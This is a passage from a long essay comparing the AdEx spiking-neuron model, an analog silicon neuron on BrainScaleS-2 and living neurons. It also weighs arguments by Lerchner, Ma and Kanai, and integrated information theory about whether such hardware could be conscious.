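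AdEx also treats the neuron as a single point, whereas a real neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites, which can produce local spikes. *A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores* (Aamir, Müller and colleagues, 2018) describes a 32-neuron prototype from the Heidelberg group that goes further than the equations. Users can join several neuron circuits through adjustable resistors, so that one circuit acts as the cell body and others as dendrites. A dendrite can also stay at a raised voltage for a long time, and the prototype imitates this by holding a circuit at a chosen voltage until a digital counter runs out. In a living dendrite, the duration depends instead on the transmitter and the channels.

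AdEx leaves out chemistry and metabolism. A cell spends energy pumping ions across its membrane, and without the pumps the concentration differences that maintain its resting voltage would run down. AdEx treats the resting value $E_l$ as a constant, so a neuron in the model needs no oxygen to keep firing. A chip stops without electricity, but it does not fail gradually, as a starved cell does.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and histamine alter a cell's channels, but AdEx doesn't represent channels separately. Guarino and colleagues therefore refitted the model for each condition. They used 30 voltage traces from published figures, covering seven types of neuron with and without neuromodulators, and found that the substances either changed the firing pattern or strengthened or weakened the existing one. An engineer could load the new parameters into a chip to imitate a neuron under dopamine,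 but finding those parameters requires first recording dopamine's effect on a comparable cell.

In their data, the control recordings from the cerebellum come from tissue at 31 to 33 degrees Celsius, while the recording with muscarine, which imitates acetylcholine, comes from a different study at 21 to 23 degrees. Ten degrees make a large difference to a neuron. AdEx represents the effects of the drug and the cold with the same few parameters, so the fit cannot separate them.

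### Ending a spike by rule

The AdEx membrane equation describes the start of a spike but not its end. Once the voltage is $v$ slope factors above the soft threshold, the exponential term drives it to infinity in about $e^{-v}$ membrane time constants, and the equation has no solution after that. The reset rule must be applied before then. Billaudelle and colleagues list this rule separately from the equations, as a pair of "jump conditions" for $V$ and $w$.

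A program can carry out the rule literally by overwriting two stored numbers, but a capacitor's voltage cannot jump instantaneously, because that would take an infinite current.

Aamir and colleagues instead use a comparator, a circuit that detects which of two voltages is higher, to monitor the membrane. When the membrane voltage reaches the firing threshold, the comparator's output switches and triggers a pulse of adjustable length. During the pulse, the amplifier that normally supplies the leak pulls the membrane towards the reset voltage rather than the resting voltage, and conducts about ten times as strongly. When the pulse ends, the amplifier goes back to supplying the leak.

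So the reset on the chip takes time. With the settings for Brette and Gerstner's cell and a voltage factor of 10, the membrane time constant falls from 9.4 microseconds to about 0.94 during the pulse. A membrane that starts 806 millivolts above its reset value would still be 95 millivolts above it after 2 microseconds and 4 millivolts after 5, even if the amplifier stayed proportional over that range. Scaled back to the cell, a refractory time of 2 milliseconds would leave the voltage almost 10 millivolts too high.

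People added the reset rule to the equations by hand, but that does not make the reset on the chip observer-relative, because a technician could find the comparator and the pulse with a probe. The cell, however, has nothing like them. No part of its membrane compares the voltage with a reference, and its spike begins and ends because channels respond to voltage. Its sodium channels then become available again gradually, so a strong current can trigger a second spike somewhat early, whereas the chip's refractory time ends when the pulse does.

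### How well the model predicts spikes

Brette and Gerstner tested AdEx by giving it the same input as the detailed model, randomly fluctuating excitatory and inhibitory conductances that imitate the signals a neuron receives in an active cortex. They used 15 scenarios of 20 seconds each, in which the detailed model fired between 4 and 35 times a second. They ran each scenario twice with different random fluctuations, once to estimate the parameters and once for the test. A spike counted as correct if the two models fired within 2 milliseconds of each other.

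AdEx missed 4 percent of the detailed model's spikes, and 3 percent of its own spikes had no match in the detailed model. Spikes placed at random would have done far worse, because at 20 spikes a second, the matching windows of 2 milliseconds on either side of each spike cover only 8 percent of the time.

They then removed parts of the model. With a sharp threshold instead of the exponential term, the errors rose to 12 percent missed spikes and 12 percent extra spikes. Without the jump $b$ in the adaptation current, the model missed 17 percent of the spikes, and 38 percent of those it produced were extra. Removing the coupling $a$ made little difference. AdEx did less well under a strong steady current, where its first spike came at the right moment but the timing of the two spike trains later diverged.

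These numbers show that AdEx is a good substitute for a particular model with one compartment and no noise of its own. They don't directly measure how well it matches living cells. Researchers tested models against living cells in a series of competitions from 2007 onwards, and *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) describes the first two. The organisers published the current injected into a cortical neuron and part of its response, and contestants had to predict the spikes in the rest.

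A living neuron does not respond identically to the same input each time, so the organisers repeated each stimulus several times. They counted the matching spikes, subtracted the number expected by chance, and scaled the result so that 100 means the model predicts a recording of the neuron as well as another recording of the same neuron does.

| Year | Input to the neuron | Window | AdEx | Best official entry | Simple leaky model |
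|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Fluctuating current | ±2 ms | 82 | 72 | – |
| 2008 | Fluctuating conductances | ±2 ms | 84 and 90, both modified | 91 | 48 |
| 2009 | Current from simulated neurons | ±4 ms | – | 72 or 76 | 38 at most |

AdEx ran outside the official competition in 2007. The two versions entered in 2008 differed slightly from the published model. One had a firing threshold that moved after each spike, and the other replaced a current with a conductance. Jolivet and colleagues did not consider the gap between 90 and 91 significant. The simple leaky model, which has no adaptation and no exponential term, came far behind.

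*Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) gives two values for the 2009 result. The winning entry was a leaky neuron with a moving threshold and very few free parameters. *How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) reports that it correctly predicted 59.6 percent of a pyramidal cell's spikes after 38 seconds of training data. If that is the same score before scaling, the cell reproduced its own spikes only about 80 percent of the time. Gerstner and Naud concluded that threshold models with adaptation can predict all the predictable spikes. That seems to overstate the result for this cell, although scores for fast-spiking inhibitory neurons came close to 100 percent.

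It is less clear how models with separate ion channels would have done. Gerstner and Naud report in 2009 that nobody submitted one, but Naud and Gerstner later mention a few, including a late entry that would have ranked third. Such models have many more parameters to fit, and a poor fit can reduce accuracy by more than the extra detail improves it. Dendrites were manageable in at least one experiment, which placed one electrode in the cell body and another 600 to 700 micrometres away in a dendrite. The best model was a threshold model with two additional equations, and it scored 84.

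Later work moved from single cells to large collections. Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues (2015), in *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models*, found that a related model predicted both the spikes and the voltage between them in several types of cell. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted simplified models to 645 recorded neurons and found that the more complex versions better predicted responses to new stimuli.

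The most recent work on AdEx mostly fits the model or shows which firing patterns it can produce. *Evaluation and comparison of methods for neuronal parameter optimization* (2024) fits ten AdEx parameters to a hippocampal cell as one of its benchmarks, using the number of spikes, the delay before the first one, and the voltage outside the spikes. Kaiser and colleagues used similar features, including the delay before the first spike and the depth of the dip after it, to recover the settings of a neuron on BrainScaleS-2. *An Optimization Framework for Automated Assessment of Biological Plausibility of Spiking Neurons* (2026) tested which biological firing patterns a model can generate, and AdEx generated all those discussed. That is an easier test than predicting when a particular cell will fire next, so the competitions remain the better evidence.

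### Two approximations do not make a match

None of the competitions involved a chip, so the case for shared dynamics combines two comparisons, one of a cell with the AdEx equations and one of a circuit with the same equations. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* uses the same reasoning to define a duplicate. If two systems each have exactly the structure of one model, they have the same structure as each other. Brinz grants that no physical system matches a model exactly, but says the measurements need only stay within an accepted margin of error.

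But if the chip and the cell each match the model only approximately, they may not match each other as closely. Suppose the margin is 2 milliseconds and the AdEx model fires at 100 milliseconds. A cell that fires at 98.5 matches the model, and so does a chip whose spike time converts to 101.5, yet the chip and the cell are 3 milliseconds apart. The two matches therefore support only the weaker claim that the chip and the cell fire within 4 milliseconds of each other. Testing whether they agree within 2 milliseconds requires injecting the same scaled current into both and comparing their spikes directly.

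Even the numbers that chip and cell are supposed to share are less definite on the biological side. Brette and Gerstner estimated the adaptation time constant by triggering spikes with regular pulses. They got 163 milliseconds at 5 pulses a second, 144 at 10 and 120 at 20, and used the middle value. That makes the ratio $\tau_w/\tau_m$ 15.4, but it would have been 17.4 or 12.8 with the other two. The jump $b$ varied much less, at 81, 80 and 78 picoamperes. On the chip, the time constant belongs to a particular capacitor and the amplifier that discharges it. The detailed model contains no single process that AdEx's adaptation equation describes exactly, and a living cell presumably doesn't either.

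### Drugs and temperature

Interventions show more clearly where chip and cell differ. Researchers who build detailed models and those who build simple ones agree on this. Gerstner and Naud write that threshold models cannot predict the effects of temperature, chemical changes in the surroundings or drugs that act on ion channels, whereas Hodgkin-Huxley-type models can.

Applying a drug to the chip would prove little, since the chip has no channels for it to block. A fairer test is whether some change to the circuit corresponds to the drug, and sometimes one does. *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* (2025) analyses recordings from cortical neurons in a bath of two drugs that block input from other cells. A chip user gets the same result by disconnecting the synapses, and in the equation both remove everything from $I$ except the injected current.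 A drug that blocks the slow potassium channels also has a rough counterpart, because the user can switch off the adaptation circuit.

Tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, and the corresponding part of the circuit should be the one that supplies the exponential current. A neuron that depends on sodium channels for its spikes stops spiking under tetrodotoxin, however much current the experimenter injects. The chip can still spike with its exponential current switched off. If the user has set the comparator to 700 millivolts, which barely changes spike timing while the exponential current is on, a steady input of about 92 nanoamperes (equivalent to about 1 nanoampere in the cell) still brings the membrane to that voltage and triggers a spike. The exponential term therefore only shapes the chip's approach to a spike, which the comparator produces.

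Temperature affects both systems, but through different physics. Ion channels open and close roughly three times as fast when the tissue is 10 degrees warmer. In the silicon neuron, Aamir and colleagues' equation for the exponential transistor contains the thermal voltage, which is proportional to absolute temperature. Warming the chip from 25 to 35 degrees raises this voltage by 3.4 percent. If nothing else in the circuit changed, a slope $\Delta_T$ of 20 millivolts would become 20.7. The transistor's threshold also shifts, so a real chip would need recalibrating.

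The two effects can lead to different behaviour. If the channels behind adaptation in Brette and Gerstner's cell became three times as fast and everything else stayed the same, $\tau_w/\tau_m$ would fall from 15.4 to 5.1, and its product with $a/g_l$ would fall from about 2 to about 0.7. Because the product would be below 1, the warmed cell could fire at arbitrarily low rates under Touboul and Brette's rule. A small change in the chip's slope would not take the chip across that boundary, because the product does not depend on the slope.

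An engineer could restore the match by programming the chip with the warm cell's parameters, but would need to know how warmth affects the cell, which can't be worked out from the AdEx equations or the circuit. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, thinks a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". If drugs and heat count as inputs, the evidence supports her view.

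### Is the choice of level up to an observer?

A defender of the chip can accept all these differences and reply that chip and cell share their dynamics at the level of AdEx, where the input is an injected current and the output is spikes, but somebody had to choose that level. Chirimuuta argues that when people call a detail irrelevant, we have to ask "to whom?" and "for what purposes". A researcher studying a network of a million neurons may not care how a spike ends, but someone developing an epilepsy drug cares a great deal and would not accept that a circuit without sodium channels has a neuron's dynamics.

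The prediction tests contain such choices as well. In 2007, one of the competition's other challenges asked for the response to steps and ramps of current, and the organisers judged it by twelve criteria. They gave half the weight to whichever criterion a model did worst on, a quarter to the next worst, and so on. An average would have been just as legitimate and might have produced another winner. Research groups also simplify the neuron for their own purposes. *Short-term plasticity influences episodic memory recall*, for example, drops the coupling $a$ from AdEx altogether.

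The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" offers a way to resist the conclusion that the level is therefore observer-relative. It proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter after allowing for them. AdEx does well by this standard because, given the input, eight numbers were enough to place nearly all of several thousand spikes to within 2 milliseconds. Although people chose the eight quantities, they could not choose how many spikes would match.

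Brette and Gerstner's search for the threshold is an even better example. For each scenario, they found the threshold that made the simple model fire at the same average rate as the detailed one. With a sharp threshold, that value varied between scenarios. With a slope of 2 millivolts, it was almost the same, about −50.4 millivolts, in all but the three scenarios with the fastest firing, which they set aside. Their method did not guarantee that a single threshold would work for a dozen different inputs. That result would be hard to explain if the threshold were only a convenience for the people describing the cell.

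The margin of error is also only partly a matter of taste. Naud and Gerstner report that a model's score hardly depends on the window chosen for matching spikes, as long as it is between about 2 and 15 milliseconds, depending on the neuron. With a much narrower window, the matches disappear because the timing of the neuron's own spikes varies too much from one repetition to the next. This noise limits how precisely a model can usefully describe the cell's spike times, and a physiologist can find that limit by repeating the stimulus. For other features, such as the shape of the spike, people still have to decide what counts as close.

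Earlier work cited by Brette and Gerstner also gives a reason to expect coarse patterns in neurons. In that work, changing several parameters of a detailed model in certain combinations left its spikes unchanged. Two cells with different numbers of each channel can then behave alike, and a description that lists every channel would miss what they have in common.

Other equations predict about as well, which weakens this defence. In the 2008 competition, AdEx with a moving threshold tied with a model that has no exponential term, and in 2009 a leaky neuron with a moving threshold won. If successful prediction shows that a pattern is present in the cell, it is unclear which of these equations the cell follows. The models that did well all had some kind of leak, a threshold and a way of firing less readily after spikes, and models without the last of these did badly. The competitions therefore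 support the more modest claim that the chip and the cell share these features. Showing that they also share AdEx's particular ratios would need separate evidence.

Such evidence is available in principle, because the rival equations predict different responses to some interventions even when they predict the same spikes. Suppose a physiologist triggers three spikes in quick succession and then holds the membrane at −60 millivolts. According to AdEx, each spike adds about 80 picoamperes of adaptation current, so holding the voltage takes roughly 240 picoamperes more than before, and the extra current fades over about 140 milliseconds. A neuron that only raised its threshold would need no extra current. The physiologist can therefore measure the current to determine which description fits a given cell, and the physiologist's purposes don't affect the reading.

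So a realist can answer Chirimuuta's question. Someone's purposes determine which description of a neuron they look for, but whether that description fits depends on the world. Brinz gives the example of two kinds of artificial heart. One is mechanical and pumps blood but contains no living tissue. The other, which researchers have printed from human cells, resembles a heart in its anatomy but cannot pump. A surgeon and an immunologist will disagree about which is the better copy, but their interests don't affect whether the printed heart can pump. Dennett allowed that observers with different interests may follow different patterns in the same data and tolerate different amounts of error, but he did not think this made the patterns unreal.

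However, this answer requires the realist to give up the unqualified statement that the chip has a neuron's dynamics. No one can check that statement without a specified level of description and margin of error, just as no one can check whether two things are "the same size" without knowing whether it means height or weight. Searle could fairly point out that enthusiasts often leave both unstated. Once both are specified, the claim can turn out false, as it does under tetrodotoxin or a change of temperature.

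### Digital simulations inherit the same gaps

A program that solves the AdEx equations omits the same channels, dendrites and chemistry as the chip, and it models the effect of tetrodotoxin no better. Even without the exponential term, the program's neuron still fires whenever the stored voltage reaches the threshold. The simplification therefore gives no reason to prefer either machine. If anything, it favours the digital one, because a programmer can replace AdEx with the detailed model's five equations in an afternoon, whereas BrainScaleS-2's circuits are fixed in silicon.

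This problem is also separate from the need to convert volts into millivolts. An engineer could in principle build an AdEx neuron that runs at the cell's own voltages and speed. It would need no conversion, but it would still have no sodium channels. Mahowald and Douglas's circuit does have separate ion currents, but its spikes are on the wrong scale.

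## Three verdicts on analog chips in the debate over machine consciousness

A silicon neuron and a program that both follow the AdEx model leave out the same channels, dendrites and chemistry. If only one of them shares something important with a brain, the reason must lie in how the two machines work inside. This matters most in the debate over machine consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee. Many people in that debate are *computational functionalists*, who hold that any system that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever it is made of. But if a machine computes only because somebody interprets it, functionalism has a problem, because whether someone has a headache doesn't seem to depend on anyone's interpretation.

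### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) uses this worry to argue that software cannot be conscious. He works at Google DeepMind but presents the argument as his own, not the company's.

Lerchner argues that a computer's voltages exist in the machine, but the abstract states they stand for are concepts, which exist only in a creature that has formed them from experience. The mapping between the voltages and the states is an association in that creature's mind. He concludes that computation needs a *mapmaker*, a living subject that already has experiences, and so cannot be the source of experience.

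Lerchner distinguishes between physical settling and the assignment of symbols. He accepts as a physical fact that a transistor holding steady at 5 volts has settled into a stable state, but counting that state as a 1 is a further step. In this step, which he calls *alphabetization*, a mapmaker treats many slightly different physical states as one symbol from a finite list. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts has real effects, but it makes no difference to the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. Piccinini had argued that the mechanism itself determines which voltages belong together. Lerchner replies that this account still relies on a mapmaker and only hides that fact.

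He thinks analog machines, too, compute only relative to an observer. An analog clock's gears and springs tell the time only because someone reads a certain angle as three o'clock. He expects the same of fully analog neuromorphic chips. When anyone identifies a voltage or a pattern of charge as a "readout" or a "hidden state" (terms for a network's output and its internal activity), a mapmaker has already assigned it a meaning.

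A silicon neuron is a poor fit for Lerchner's requirement that information processing, in the strict sense, use a finite alphabet. When BrainScaleS-2 is set up to run Brette and Gerstner's neuron model, raising the membrane voltage from 400 to 500 millivolts increases the leak current by about 26 nanoamperes, nearly half the steady current that makes the neuron fire. These voltages have different effects before anyone sorts them into symbols, and a user who treated them as the same would mispredict the next spike. Lerchner names his requirement after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, but Shannon's theory also covers continuous signals, such as the voltage on a noisy telephone line.

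His clock example has a similar problem. People decide what the angles of the hands mean, but the gears turn the hour hand once for every twelve turns of the minute hand, whatever numbers people paint on the dial.

### Beethoven backwards

Lerchner's main evidence that physics doesn't determine which computation a device performs is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one decoding key, the series is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. With others, he says, it is the melody played backwards or a stream of stock prices.

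The stock prices are a fair example. The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat, so a device that uses a different voltage for each pitch would produce the same voltage three times and then another. Someone can read the first voltage as 83 dollars and the second as 79, and nothing in the device makes this wrong. But whether the voltages are read as notes or prices, the pattern is still three equal values followed by a different one.

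However, no fixed key lets the listener read the device as playing the melody backwards. The backwards melody starts with an E flat followed by three Gs, so the listener would have to read the device's first state as E flat and its second as G, although both are the same voltage. A key that also depended on the time could do this, but then the listener's clock would supply part of the pattern, much as it did when a discharging capacitor passed for a spiking neuron. A fixed key would also work if the device had some further state that differed at every step.

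An observer could instead reverse the time axis and read the recording from its end. Both of the silicon neuron's time constants would become negative, but their ratio would still be 15.4, so the observer could not detect the reversal from the dimensionless groups. A technician could reveal it by injecting a pulse of charge. The circuit's voltage changes only after the pulse, however the observer reads the recording, so the observer would have to describe the change as happening before the pulse.

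Ma and Kanai give a similar reply to the melody example. They say that a single run leaves the interpretation open, but a real mechanism has many possible runs, and its responses to other inputs limit which descriptions fit.

So Lerchner's argument applies to the labels people give the circuit's states, but not to how those states affect one another. He could accept this, since he describes a machine's physical states as objective and disputes the claim that *computation* produces experience. A defender of the silicon neuron who claims only that the circuit has certain dynamics, whether or not it computes, does not yet disagree with him.

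### Sensors, converters and what a machine is made of

Some functionalists answer that a robot's symbols gain a meaning of their own once sensors and motors connect them to the world. Lerchner calls this the *transduction fallacy*. A sensor turns heat or light into a voltage, and a converter that somebody has calibrated turns the voltage into a number. The program manipulates the numbers, and a motor turns the results back into force. He compares the robot to a weather model, which does not become an atmosphere when it receives live data from thermometers.

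His description fits a dynamic clamp well, since its computer works on numbers between two converters. It doesn't fit an analog circuit in which the sensor's current flows straight onto the membrane capacitor, because nothing is converted to a number. Someone still has to choose the size of the current, but the capacitor charges without anyone assigning a symbol to it. Ma and Kanai add that turning continuous signals into discrete ones cannot by itself disqualify a machine, since living neurons do something similar when they fire all-or-nothing spikes.

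Lerchner says an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its "specific physical constitution", never because of the program it runs. This concession matters more for an analog chip than for software, because the chip's defenders already rely on its physics.

He distinguishes simulating a process from having it by pointing out that a graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis without making glucose. By that standard, the silicon neuron does part of what a neuron does. It moves real charge onto a capacitor, and with suitable amplifiers its current can make a living cell fire, but it releases no neurotransmitter and uses no sugar.

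Lerchner is harsher about replacing neurons with chips. In a thought experiment by Chalmers, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience would fade meanwhile. Lerchner answers that replacing neurons with chips that copy only the pattern of spikes removes the metabolism that experience depends on. Existing chips cannot be used to test this disagreement, since an AdEx neuron would not match a real neuron's outputs under changes of temperature or drugs.

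But his answer is a claim about which physical processes produce experience, and claims about symbols don't support it. He says his argument doesn't need a theory of consciousness. It may not need one to rule out software, but to rule out the chip he would have to say which part of a neuron's physical constitution matters and why, and that would take a theory of consciousness. Ma and Kanai make a related point about photosynthesis. Everyone agrees that making glucose takes chemistry, but whether having an experience takes a neuron's chemistry is in dispute.

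### Labels, variables and grain

Ma and Kanai grant that symbols people assign from outside are observer-relative, and that no account of consciousness should rest on them. They defend a narrower position, *intrinsic computational functionalism*: if consciousness is computational, it depends on structures that a system has in virtue of its own organisation. Their case turns on separating three things that people do when they identify a computation. Applied to a silicon neuron, the separation looks like this:

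| What people settle | On the silicon neuron | What could show they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Calling a voltage "membrane potential", or stating it in millivolts of a cell | Nothing about the chip by itself |
| Variables, boundary and interventions | Tracking two capacitors, leaving out temperature, and testing with injected current | The dependences they predict fail to appear |
| Grain, meaning how finely to distinguish states | Deciding whether 400 and 401 millivolts count as different | The circuit's own transitions, once people have agreed on a measure |

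Scale factors belong mainly in the first row, because rescaling the readings doesn't change the circuit's behaviour. But unlike a name, a scale factor can be wrong once someone claims that the chip models a particular cell.

Choosing the membrane capacitor belongs in the second row. Someone could instead pick the monitoring pin or the temperature of the silicon. Ma and Kanai argue that such a choice, unlike a label, leads to predictions. For example, a user who took the pin to be the membrane would wrongly predict what stops the spikes.

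Once the capacitor and the injected current are fixed, the circuit's response doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. With the settings for Brette and Gerstner's cell, the neuron stays silent at a steady 20 nanoamperes and fires at a steady 80.

One way to select the grain is by *effective information*, a measure that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used to compare coarse and fine descriptions of a system. An experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and measures how much they can infer about the starting state from the next one.

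Take a noisy circuit with four voltage ranges. Noise shuffles the voltage at random among the lowest three, but a voltage in the highest range stays there. The next state could be any of the four, which makes two bits of uncertainty. Three times out of four, part of that uncertainty is only noise among three ranges, so the effective information is

$$2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 0.81\ \text{bits}$$

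If the experimenter merges the three low ranges into one state, the circuit has two states, low and high, and always stays in the one it started in. The starting state can then be determined with certainty from the next one, which gives 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher because of how the circuit behaves, regardless of which description anyone prefers. Similarly, distinguishing a silicon neuron's voltages much more finely than its noise allows would gain nothing, while merging 400 millivolts with 500 would lose a difference that affects the next spike.

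### Two criteria and a neuron that can fail one

Ma and Kanai set two conditions for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. The property must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing how they affect one another. It must also depend on an organisation in which the variables constrain one another, and interventions must reveal that organisation.

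A bimetallic strip, the kind that bends with temperature in an old thermostat, helps show what the second condition adds. The strip bends whether or not anyone is looking, and it responds reliably when someone heats it. But they treat it as a system with a single variable, so it has no variables that constrain one another and fails the second condition.

A silicon neuron with only its leak switched on should fail for the same reason, at least below its firing threshold. With adaptation switched on, the circuit has two variables that affect each other, which seems to satisfy the condition in a minimal way. A technician can check this mutual influence by disturbing either capacitor and measuring the other. Whether the same circuit passes therefore depends on a few configuration bits.

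A digital processor running the AdEx neuron model could also pass. Ma and Kanai call floating-point codes conventional, but they regard the changes in the registers as physical events that stay the same however they are labelled. They leave open whether the machine is really organised at the level of the program's numbers rather than its circuits' voltages. They also ask that analog and neuromorphic hardware be judged separately from ordinary computers, whether the verdict on those is favourable or not.

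In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) take the digital case further with a toy machine that has two binary variables, $x$ and $y$. At each step, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, and $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of the old $x$ and the input is 1. One version stores $x$ and $y$ in two registers and overwrites them at every step. Another uses a fresh pair of components for each step and overwrites nothing. The two versions produce the same outputs for as long as the components last.

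The difference appears when an experimenter holds $y$ at 1. The experimenter only has to fix one component in the machine with registers, but has to fix a different component at every step in the other machine, because no single part plays the role of $y$ over time. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the version with registers has the organisation of the original.

The AdEx program described earlier writes each new voltage over the old one, so by this reasoning one group of memory cells plays the membrane's role throughout. If a programmer instead kept the history by writing each new voltage to the next place in a list, the same reasoning suggests that the program would lose the neuron's organisation, although the processor would do the same arithmetic and send the same spikes. It would be surprising if someone's experience depended on that difference. Kanai and Ma can answer that a lasting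 component may not matter for consciousness, a possibility they explicitly leave open. The silicon neuron at least avoids the puzzle, since a capacitor cannot store its next voltage anywhere else.

### The choice of variables needs a theory

People use a theory to choose a physical system's boundary, variables and permitted interventions; Ma and Kanai do not claim that the system determines its own variables. The grain is independent of observers only after these choices are made. People must also choose which measure of grain to apply, and that choice depends on what they take consciousness to be.

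A critic such as Bishop or Nasuto will say that this concedes the point, because an observer still has to choose the variables at an earlier step. But that gives the critic little of what the argument needs, because an observer who picks the wrong variables for a neuron chip gets wrong predictions about its voltages. The chip still gives the observer no reason to care about voltages rather than heat. A theory of consciousness would have to explain why one true description of the silicon bears on experience and the other does not.

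Mixed variables make the problem more acute. Kanai and Ma suggest that a system's natural units might be combinations of its physical parts. An observer of the silicon neuron could track the sum of the membrane voltage and the adaptation variable instead of either one. Testing whether a variable responds evenly to charge does not rule out the sum, because a pulse at either capacitor still shifts it by a constant amount. However, a technician can probe each capacitor, while no place on the chip holds the sum. Whether that is a good enough reason to reject the sum depends on whether the units have to be physical parts.

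Kanai and Ma's formal definitions cover systems with a finite number of states that change in discrete steps, and they say the definitions still need to be extended to continuous time and noise. An analog neuron is noisy and its voltage varies continuously. To apply the definitions now, someone would first have to divide the voltage into ranges, which is close to the operation Lerchner objected to.

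### Integrated information theory

Showing that a chip and a neuron obey the same equation, with the same dimensionless groups, does not establish that the chip meets the requirements for consciousness in *integrated information theory* (IIT). The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory starts from features that its supporters find in every experience, such as being unified. They translate each feature into a requirement on physical systems. For example, a conscious system must causally affect itself as a whole, not just through its separate parts.

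Two on-off units that copy each other at every step are a simple example. Cutting the connections between them stops each unit's next state from depending on the other, so the pair was doing something its halves cannot. If each unit copies only itself, the cut changes nothing and the pair's *integrated information* is zero. It is also zero if only one unit influences the other, because the measure uses the cut that makes the least difference, and a cut in the direction without influence changes nothing.

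According to IIT, among overlapping groups of units, only the group with the most integrated information counts as conscious. IIT's supporters call this group a *complex*. They measure the richness of its causes and effects with a further quantity, Φ, which is supposed to show how much consciousness there is.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small networks that could each run a tollbooth by counting eight coins and then opening the gate. They have the same inputs and outputs, and the same diagram of which state follows which, but different structures of cause and effect. Such differences can arise because three on-off units have eight joint states, and a counter can go through them in ordinary binary order or in an order that changes only one unit at a time. Both counters reach eight, but a given unit's next state depends on different neighbours in each.

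*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to a computer that simulates another system perfectly. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), the simulated system has four units. The computer has 117, including registers, a stored program and a clock, and it needs eight updates to work out one step of the simulated system.

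| | Simulated system | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Integrated information of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1, with high Φ for its size | 24, each with Φ of 6 or less |
| After a change to a different target | Structure changes a lot | Structure stays much the same |

Grouping the computer's units into larger blocks did not help. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, shared components that all the traffic has to pass through, and to a mismatch between the computer's natural units and the simulation's variables. They argue that a larger computer of the same design would break up in the same way. If they are right, a computer could simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having that person's experiences.

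The calculation shows what IIT implies but does not establish that computers lack experience. The extension from 117 units to a real processor also rests on an argument about architecture rather than a further calculation.

Kanai and Ma object to how IIT chooses its units. They argue that treating a computer's hardware elements as the units already imports an outsider's classification, and that a simulation might have its own organisation at a coarser grain. They also doubt that only one grain can be conscious at a time. If both a fine and a coarse description could support experience, a low score for the hardware would not settle whether the simulation is conscious. These are fair questions, but Kanai and Ma haven't yet shown that Findlay and colleagues' computer has a suitable coarser grain.

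### A chip with analog neurons and digital routing

Supporters of IIT have long been more willing to attribute consciousness to brain-like hardware. *The Problem with Phi*, a 2015 critique, reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch said an electronic device with a brain's connectivity and dynamics would be conscious, while an emulation on an ordinary computer would not. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also allows that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain.

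BrainScaleS-2 is only partly such a device. Inside each neuron, two capacitors influence each other through amplifiers, forming the kind of loop IIT requires. If a user switches off the current from the second capacitor to the membrane, influence runs only one way and the pair's integrated information should drop to zero. Between neurons, however, spikes travel as digital packets through a shared router. This router looks much like a bottleneck, although Marshall and colleagues describe neuromorphic designs in general as free of bottlenecks.

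So the network might split at the router into hundreds of tiny complexes, perhaps one for each neuron, rather than count as one system, even if its spikes matched those of a living network. A group of circuits joined by resistors, as on the Heidelberg group's 32-neuron prototype, would be more likely to form a single complex, because current flows between them in both directions without passing through the router. This is a guess from the wiring diagram, and only a calculation could confirm it.

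Nobody has done that calculation. Marshall and colleagues propose studying neuromorphic computers and name the BrainScaleS systems as a suitable platform. They expect that the chip might have little structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a structure that matches its target. The calculation would be very difficult in practice because the search for a complex has to compare a vast number of ways to divide the system. Even if each of the 512 neurons on a chip were a simple on-off unit, they would have about $10^{154}$ joint states. Bottlenecks allowed shortcuts for the 117-unit computer, and a chip without bottlenecks would be harder to analyse.

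IIT's mathematics also starts from discrete binary units. Reducing each silicon neuron to "spiking" or "not spiking" would discard the membrane voltage between spikes, which is what distinguishes the analog chip from a digital one. So although IIT seems to be the theory most favourable to analog hardware, it cannot yet describe the hardware's analog features.

In IIT, a system must have a range of alternatives open to it, and Marshall and colleagues treat indeterminism as essential to this. They plan to add controlled randomness to the neuromorphic machine and its target. BrainScaleS-2 is already noisy enough that the same settings can give one spike in one run and two in another. On this theory, the noise that engineers count as a flaw might be part of what gives the circuit causal power of its own. It is unclear whether the random motion of electrons in a transistor is the right kind of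 indeterminism.

IIT judges a machine by its physical structure, not by whether it is analog. A digital chip with a separate circuit for each neuron and direct wires between them might do better than an analog chip that sends everything through one channel. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies IIT's objection to digital consciousness as one about physical structure, and lists separately the view that consciousness requires analog processing. Someone who holds the second view can still be a computational functionalist, because the required computation might be analog. That person would care whether a neuron's state is held on a capacitor or stored as a floating-point number, but might not care whether a digital router carries the signals between neurons.

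### Causal powers and living bodies

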